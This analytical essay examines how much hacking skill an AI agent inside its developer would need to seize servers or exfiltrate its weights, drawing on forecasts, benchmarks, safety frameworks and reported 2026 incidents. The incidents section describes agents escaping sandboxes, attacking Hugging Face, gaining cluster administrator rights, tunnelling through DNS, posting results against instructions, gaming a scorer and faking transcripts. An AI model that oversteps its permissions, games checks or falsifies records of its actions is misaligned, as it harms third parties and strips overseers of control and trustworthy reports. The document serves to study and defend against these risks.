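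This suggests that the bar is lower inside, but doesn't prove it. A hacking horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, whereas RAND's figures measure how much labour an attacker can use. A hundred ordinary professionals might work for a year without solving a problem that five of the best hackers could solve. RAND's hundred people also do jobs that the polled task leaves out, such as studying the target and running servers abroad. Dean makes a similar conversion when he estimates how many top hackers an AI could replace. He says he is unsure how to model the effects of team size and assumes they roughly cancel out.

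Much of the apparent gap also depends on using RAND's OC4 budget as the outside figure. Dean's 3,000 hours for a team of five is 15,000 person-hours, more than the 10,000-hour minimum in the 2023 proposal on AI attackers. This doesn't show that the inside task is harder, because the proposal didn't assume an SL4 target.

The January poll had no question about how long a horizon an AI would need to steal the weights from outside the same SL4 datacentre. The comparison is therefore between an expert guess about an inside AI and an upper limit for outside attackers taken from a definition. A better poll would include both questions and put them to the same people.

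An inside AI would still need a lot of hacking skill, even if it needs less than an outside attacker. Fifteen thousand hours is at least a quarter of one estimate of the engineering time spent on Stuxnet, and Dean's five people are all top professionals. The participants evidently didn't think an account inside an SL4 datacentre would make a takeover easy, which is reasonable because an agent would still face most of SL4's defences after logging in.

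### Similar thresholds, different odds

Dean combines the poll with his own forecasts of hacking ability and security. He adapts RAND's security levels to the theft of model weights within two months, and allows values between the whole numbers. These are his estimates for OpenBrain's best internal model:

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
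| Security level of the weights | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Partial subversion succeeds | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion succeeds | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration succeeds | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The percentages are the AI's chances of success if it tries, and Dean leaves aside how likely it is to try. He doesn't treat 3,000 hours as a strict threshold, since he gives the AI a 30 per cent chance of partial subversion in August 2027, when its horizon is less than a seventh of that.

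Dean's odds for December 2027 are hard to reconcile with the poll. Participants thought self-exfiltration needed a horizon only about 12 per cent longer than root control did, but Dean considers partial subversion more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

In December 2027, DeepCent's model has a horizon of 4,000 hours, slightly past both polled thresholds. Dean says this would imply a 50 per cent chance of self-exfiltration, but he cuts the figure to 10 per cent because by then the weights are protected at level 5. He leaves the chance of subversion at 50 per cent.

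Some difference between self-exfiltration and subversion makes sense, because upload limits hinder an AI only if it has to copy its weights out, and Dean forecasts that the weights will be 5 terabytes by then. But the participants also assumed strong security, and they may have thought that an AI with root control of its server would already have done most of the work of getting out. Level 5 security should make root control harder too, so Dean's odds of subversion seem rather high compared with his odds of self-exfiltration. The 50 per cent for full subversion is Dean's own estimate, since nobody polled the participants about it.

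Dean's odds also depend on the developer reaching level 5 (SL5). The January participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's datacentre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. In a November 2024 poll, 17 of 27 respondents agreed that no AI company would secure its weights to that level unless the government pushed and helped it. Dean raised the January estimate because his scenario includes heavy government involvement. Without that involvement, an equally capable AI would have a better chance of getting out than his table shows.

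Dean does not put the chance of self-exfiltration near zero, even at level 5. He argues that the AI may be in a "privileged position from within the datacenter", where it can notice mistakes people made in setting up the defences. By then it may also have written most of the security code, and could have hidden weaknesses in it.

An AI that writes its developer's code has a large advantage that a hacking horizon doesn't measure. The SolarWinds attackers worked for months to get their code into trusted software, whereas a developer's model may get the same opportunity as an ordinary assignment. If it used that opportunity to weaken the defences, it would need less hacking skill to get past them. How much it could achieve would depend on who reviewed the code.

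### The bar at weaker security

Dean assumes that OpenBrain's weights are at security level (SL) 3.3 in December 2026, well below the SL4 datacentre in the poll. The poll had no question about SL3, so any figure for that level is a guess.

One crude method is to lower the threshold in proportion to the resources of the attacker that each security level should stop. The OC3 group in the table has a twentieth of the labour of an OC4 operation, which would lower the threshold from 3,000 hours to 150. RAND's budgets for the two differ by a factor of ten, which would give 300 hours. On this reasoning, an AI inside an SL3 company would need to complete tasks that take a top team roughly four to eight working weeks. A five-hour horizon is still 30 to 60 times too short, which is consistent with Dean's odds of 1 per cent or less for December 2026.

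The true bar could be much lower for some agents. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching level 3 is restricting the fast internet connections out of datacentres. That restriction would not make it harder for an agent to start an unapproved copy inside. He also places the leading American start-ups at level 2 until 2026, largely because about a thousand employees at each could work with the weights. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders. If a company at that level gave an agent a typical researcher's permissions, the agent might reach the weights without hacking anything, so the horizon needed to break in would hardly matter.

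### The five-hour forecast and measured progress

Dean derives his five-hour figure from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. The hardest problem took the fastest human team about 25 hours. Dean divides this by five because real hacking is harder than a competition, where the organisers guarantee that each problem has a solution. An AI that solved all of Cybench would therefore have a hacking horizon of five hours, and he expected such an AI in December 2026.

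It seems to have happened about eight months early. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench. Epoch also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

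Solving Cybench is weaker evidence of a five-hour horizon than it looks, because the division by five is a judgement. Cybench's human completion times are also doubtful. Peters estimated in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025) that the best models completed six-minute tasks half the time, and that this task length doubled about every five months. Dean's figures imply a horizon of about 22 minutes by then. When a commenter objected that Cybench's times are hard to compare with other human completion times, Peters agreed and said that relying on them might have made his horizons too short.

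Other researchers who have timed or consulted human experts measure one expert's time, while Dean measures a team's, so five hours for his team of five is 25 person-hours. A study by the safety group Lyptus Research, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 452*, found that two leading models from early 2026 had 50 per cent horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 expert-hours. If a team of five works five times as fast as one expert, those models were at less than 40 minutes on Dean's scale, somewhat behind his forecast. If the extra people hardly speed up the work, the models were at around three hours, well ahead of his forecast.

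Later models are too capable for the available tests to measure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. These tasks take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, so they are too short to show whether the model could do 25 person-hours of work. They also involve small, self-contained targets. Newer OpenAI models have since taken over a hardened simulated network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives 15.4 hours for one model's median run, but that is the AI's own running time and can't be read as a hacking horizon.

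The first part of Dean's hacking forecast therefore looks about right or too slow. The later part is much more speculative. In it, the horizon grows from 400 hours to 200,000 in four months because Dean ties hacking ability to the speed of AI research, which in his scenario becomes 1,000 times faster than it would be without AI.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked some of its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and found that AI was speeding up research less than predicted. It gave no figure for hacking. AI seemed very strong at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how good it was alone. The report didn't revisit the 271-day and 303-day thresholds. By contrast, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent scorecard, likens Mythos to the AI the scenario expected in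 early 2027. It also notes that AI Futures Project has brought some of its forecasts forward again.

Without a research boom, the polled thresholds are further away than Dean expected. AISI estimated that, before Mythos Preview, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 5 hours in April 2026 to 3,000 hours would take a little over nine doublings, or until late 2029, about two years later than in the scenario. Models would reach the 150 to 300 hours guessed for an SL3 company in 2028. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster one. If they did, both dates would come sooner.

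## What the incidents of 2026 show about access and skill

The security professionals in Dean's poll had to imagine an AI taking over the server it ran on. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did something close to that. They broke out of their closed test environment, attacked another company, and later took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed smaller incidents that year, in which models got onto the internet or into other people's systems without permission.

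The relevant facts about each incident are what access the agent had, which boundary it crossed, how much hacking skill that took, and whether the target was inside or outside the developer.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with ordinary programming tools and no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through an internal package server. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

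The incidents began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them all a shared login that let them write files there. Reaching the internet from the server was harder, but by 26 May some agents had found a flaw that let them do it. A month later, agents used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the server.

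OpenAI missed a chance to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server crashed on 4 July. Responders then found an administrator account that the agents had created, rebuilt the server, and withdrew the shared login from new work. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

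By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained their sandboxes. One of them tried to go online, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got past them by exploiting the package server.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents reached one another by misusing permissions they already had, and reached the internet by finding previously unknown software flaws. By OpenAI's account, they found at least three such flaws in the package server in under three weeks. On RAND's scale, that looks more like the work of a strong criminal group than of a lone opportunist. However, the flaws were all in one product, which is far less than a state's stock of flaws in many products.

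### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data, including credentials for the company's own systems. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on those servers.

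They went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets, read some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused outside accounts and another company's cloud application to store files and relay traffic.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the attack at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

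The agents were outsiders at Hugging Face, since running inside OpenAI gave them tools and computing time but no account there. The exposed credentials made the first foothold easy to gain, but the rest of the attack took real hacking. OpenAI describes the systems they attacked as "hardened", although that is hard to judge from its account, and the company has some interest in making its models' success look difficult.

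The attack also shows how much labour a developer can supply by accident. If 500 agents worked on it for 20 hours, that would be 10,000 agent-hours, equal in number to the 2023 proposal's minimum for an attack on a high-value target. An agent-hour may accomplish much less than a human hour, and many agents duplicated one another's work. Still, the agents did this work over a single weekend, during what OpenAI thought was a routine test.

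The agents also shared what they learned. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, so the group could learn from the results. A model that treats the agents' attempts as independent therefore fits this attack poorly, because once one agent found a way in, hundreds of others could use it.

The agents' commands reached Hugging Face, but the models that generated them were still running on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping the test, but it didn't know it needed to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, after investigating a separate alert.

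### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, or "flag", to prove it had broken into a target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for using a forbidden method, so they looked for ways to fool it.

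This explanation is more convincing, because agents that could already generate the flags had little use for an answer key. The investigators understood that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were guarding against. If so, the agents could have passed their tasks without attacking Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks contributed a lot to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, or 22 per cent, but that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and that agents did this more often as training went on.

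None of this requires a hidden plan to escape. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. This is worrying for a company that relies on one copy of a model to object to another's behaviour.

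The agents also tampered with the records of their own work, developing a way to make a record show one command while a different one ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such fakes. Those fakes were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, a developer can't assume that its record of an agent's commands is accurate once the agent has broken out of its sandbox.

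The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on the questions they would answer. OpenAI set the dates they covered and could redact non-public information, though they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. Because there was far too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, but the account of motive deserves more caution because the researchers could check only a small part of the agents' reasoning themselves.

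### Control of a research cluster

The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems are more relevant to rogue internal deployments than the Hugging Face breach is. OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the events that led to that breach, and the independent investigators did not cover the most serious of them, so the evidence here comes only from OpenAI.

On 19 July, agents in a sandbox noticed that the machine running it had a publicly known flaw in its operating system. They adapted an existing attack, gained root control of the machine and moved on to others. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to become administrators of the server again, and then of a whole cluster. They also obtained credentials for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its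 cloud accounts.

The later agents needed less skill because earlier agents had already done part of the work. An agent can therefore start with whatever access earlier agents left behind, as well as the permissions the developer intended to give it. A developer that assesses each agent separately could miss this.

Participants in Dean's poll put the bar for root control of a server in an SL4 datacentre at 271 days of a top team's work. Leading models in mid-2026 were far below that on every published measure, but OpenAI's agents took root control of a machine using a flaw that was already public. The most likely explanation is that this part of OpenAI's network was well below SL4. Another possibility is that a large group of agents can do much harder tasks than a test of one agent suggests.

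OpenAI still controlled the cluster, because its ordinary commands worked. Within hours, responders shut down six workloads the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. The agents had administrator rights but had not locked anyone out. They had also taken over machines that run agents' code, but OpenAI gives no indication that they used those machines to run an unauthorised copy of a model.

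The clean-up took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, but it then found another version still running with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had presumably authorised that version, yet overlooked it for six days while actively searching, so it could also overlook a small rogue deployment.

### A public post and a question to a chatbot

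The Hugging Face incident began in a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI's models have also got around restrictions while doing other work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

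The sandbox should have blocked the post, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its results. That took some skill, though probably not much, and persistence seems to have mattered at least as much. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries. The leak was harmless, but it could not be undone, and a more valuable research idea could leak just as easily.

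OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed earlier cases. In one case they missed, which OpenAI judged minor, the model explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried and failed to enter other staff's machines.

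On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked the agent's attempt to contact a public chatbot directly. The agent then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent the chatbot questions through that gap. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions.

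The agent had to be resourceful, but it didn't break into anything. OpenAI had left open a route that it had treated as closed in its safety case. Such a route is far too slow to move terabytes of weights, but it could carry a short piece of confidential information.

OpenAI noticed the September incident much faster than the one in July, when 11 days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert that led to the investigation. This time, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

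### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

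In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.

In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

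The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not have to escape from anything. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the decision to go online, since the models had been told they were in a simulation, but less fair for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

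### The answers side by side

| Incident | Access the agent had | Boundary crossed | Hacking skill | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards at OpenAI | Use of a shared package server | Isolation between agents | Almost none | Inside |
| Escape from the sandbox, July | Programming tools and the package server | Block on internet access | High, including new software flaws | Inside |
| Hugging Face | None at the target, but exposed credentials were available | Hugging Face's access controls | Low for the first foothold, then high | Outside |
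| OpenAI's research cluster | A sandbox, and in one test keys left by earlier agents | Limits on administrator rights | Moderate, using a public flaw and the leftover keys | Inside |
| Post on GitHub | A research sandbox | Block on outside access, and an instruction | Moderate, with about an hour's search for a flaw | Control inside, public site outside |
| Questions to a chatbot | An offline copy of the web | Block on internet access | Low, using a gap in filtering | Control inside, public service outside |
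| Anthropic's tests | Open internet, by mistake | Three organisations' access controls | Low, using basic techniques | Outside |

The incidents support the idea that access can replace skill. Agents needed little or no exploitation where a developer had left a shared server writable or a connection open, and considerably more where the developer had closed the obvious routes. Credentials that others had left exposed also reduced the need for skill. The agents used such credentials to gain their foothold at Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reused a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

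The incidents don't show that inside targets are always easier to hack. Escaping from OpenAI's sandbox took more skill than breaking into the organisations in Anthropic's tests. The state benchmark is meant for well-defended targets, which many organisations are not. An agent in a tight sandbox may also have less useful access than the word "insider" suggests. To measure how much inside access lowers the bar, researchers would need to test the same model against the same target from inside and outside, and none of these incidents provides that comparison.

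Most of the serious hacking happened in tests that asked for hacking and left off the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Ordinary internal agents may therefore behave this way less often, though they may still have the skill to do it. However, the agents behind the GitHub post and the chatbot questions were not doing hacking tests.

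No model is known to have stolen its own weights in any of these incidents. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself, and OpenAI's account describes the theft of credentials, code and data but not of weights. After the attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. It may have been unsure whether the agents could have reached the weights, or it may only have wanted to stop anyone from using the model. The agents were trying to pass a test, and copying terabytes of weights would not have helped, so their leaving the weights alone is weak evidence that they could not have taken them.

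## Which capability test fits which threat

The usefulness of a hacking test for judging a model inside its developer depends on where the test starts the model, what the model has to reach and whether anyone tries to stop it. Most published tests leave out defenders. Many also start the model somewhere between an outsider's position and an employee's, so their results don't apply directly to either.

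### Capture-the-flag problems

In a capture-the-flag problem, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 such short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time a year later.

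These problems are very different from a real operation. The model knows exactly what it is looking for, and it may have seen published solutions during training. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists both limitations. Each problem also tests only one skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Single-task tests therefore seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because they hide these failures and make models look more capable than they are. Irregular concludes instead that such tests underestimate the risk.

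Capture-the-flag problems fit the insider's task no better. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents made much of their progress using a shared login and keys that earlier agents had left behind. A test about software flaws barely measures whether a model notices that an account has more permissions than it should.

The best models have also largely outgrown these tests. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin co-founder David Slater says his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has some interest in calling the free alternatives "useless". But Epoch AI also found that benchmarks on which models score close to the maximum hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks.

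### The Last Ones

AISI built its cyber range "The Last Ones" to test a whole operation. The range simulates a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, on a company with about 20 machines in four network sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, but AISI also found that the later version could complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones.

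The Last Ones range is tiny compared with a state operation. RAND assumes a standard state operation uses up to 100 people for a year, or about 200,000 working hours, which is ten thousand times AISI's estimate for the range. The model also starts with access to the network, so it skips the break-in. Nobody defends the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, which a state team puts much of its effort into avoiding.

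AISI's test starts from a position closer to an insider's, but its goal is different. An agent inside a developer may need only one more permission to reach the weights or start an unapproved copy, and it has no reason to take over every machine on the way. AISI drew the modest conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. The agent would have to get its extra permission at a company that is probably much better defended.

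A failure on the range is also hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that AISI's tests can't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for an insider because a short unapproved job requires little planning, while a persistent rogue deployment requires a lot.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that monitors computers for signs of attack. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

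On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but that is high enough to worry any defender. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, well under the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. (That price covers running the model, not creating it.)

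AISI gave the models no login and intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. A misconfigured router instead let them reach protected internal services directly, an easier start than planned. AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The accident made Zero Energy a worse test of an outside attack and a better test of an inside attack. The models were roughly like someone who has plugged a laptop into the office network but has no account. A developer's agent has an account and often knows something about how the company works, so it might find a similar network easier to attack.

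A developer, however, would presumably have people watching. Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no security team responded to alerts. Help Net Security reports that AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

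Another test suggests that models have improved least at evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on network attack tasks and 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 94 and 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were only six points apart on Irregular's network tasks but at opposite extremes on Zero Energy, which shows how little a nearly saturated test can reveal.

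Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", although AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. The two organisations evidently mean different things by "hardened", so a claim that a model can or can't beat hardened targets needs to describe the defences.

### A test that starts with an employee's access

The test closest to an insider's task is probably one that AISI ran on itself. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff set several leading models to work on a staging copy of the institute's research platform. A staging copy works like the real system but has no real users or data.

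The staff assumed an attacker with the access of an ordinary researcher. In one version, an agent worked alone and tried to read information that a researcher shouldn't be able to see. In another, a security specialist approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand. Both versions uncovered a mistake, previously unknown to AISI, in how the platform separated its users. An attacker could chain five steps to reach other researchers' work and data. One model found the attack for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

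The copy had the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of the activity, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. The basic system's failure may be the most useful result for a developer, because it shows that staff should not have been relying on that system.

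AISI doesn't name the models or give their success rates, and it ran the exercise on a research platform, which differs from a leading developer's datacentre. The staff told the agent to attack, so the exercise measured its ability and not its inclination. The result also becomes outdated quickly, because AISI has fixed the mistake and the same model would now have to find another way. But the exercise tests whether an agent with particular permissions can exceed them on a particular network, which no public benchmark can do.

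Reading the code alone is a poor substitute, as a third version shows. When AISI gave a model the platform's source code to review, it produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most staff time even though it was the easiest to set up.

### Which attacker the formal thresholds assume

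Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company promises further tests or safeguards. The table paraphrases several thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. The last column is an interpretation, because most of the definitions don't fully describe an attacker.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Attacker it seems to assume |
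|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | A person with some training |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish | An AI carrying out the whole attack |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a novice exploit major flaws, or help a well-resourced expert use new strategies against hardened targets | A novice, or a strong professional or state team |
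| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Attackers who want to do more than their staff can manage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A highly capable AI that needs no human help |

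None of these definitions specifies what access an attacker starts with. Like the think-tank threshold for autonomous cyber agents, they mostly describe attacks on other people's systems, where it is natural to assume the attacker has no account. A developer could count an attack that began inside, but the wording doesn't require it to test for one.

State attackers feature less in the thresholds than in forecasts of catastrophe. The Forum finds broad agreement on two dangers: models that enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. It says the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Its report doesn't cover safeguards that protect the models.

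In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, after automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Zero Energy later provided evidence that fits OpenAI's second condition for that level quite closely, because AISI gave the models only an objective and they devised new techniques to reach it. The rating is a good reason for banks and hospitals to worry about who can use Astra, but it doesn't show whether an Astra agent inside OpenAI could reach the weights, because that also depends on the agent's account and the defences around it.

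*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the analogy of a gate and a ladder. The "gate" is the point at which some harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the "ladder" is everything the actor can use to reach it. Nobody starts at the bottom, since a state may already have money and staff, and an insider already has access. The important questions are how many rungs the actor is missing and whether AI can supply them.

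CSIS recommends separate evaluations for novices, experts, organisations and states. These cover only what people can do with a model's help, although CSIS recognises that a model can sometimes be the actor. A fifth evaluation should test what the model itself can do with the permissions its developer has given it.

### Rules that treat the model as an insider

European rules address this point more explicitly than the hacking thresholds do. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its Appendix 4.4, which Delaney and colleagues quote, requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models."

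This wording clearly covers a model that copies its own weights out. It doesn't mention rogue internal deployment, though a regulator could argue that a rogue copy's interference with the company's research was sabotage. The duty also doesn't depend on a hacking score. That seems right, because a developer that waited for a model to reach state-level skill might start protecting itself too late.

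Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe their security measures. This could give regulators some of the information they need to judge what access an agent starts with. But the Code binds only companies that have signed it, and Delaney and colleagues say the AI Act does not specify whether its duties cover internal use.

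New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's SB 53. Both require developers to have a plan for managing internal risks and to review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, but neither prescribes a test.

Developers also recognise the problem in their frameworks, but largely outside their cyber thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, has a separate threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". One team can therefore measure how well a model hacks while another judges whether it could undermine the company, without either team testing the two together.

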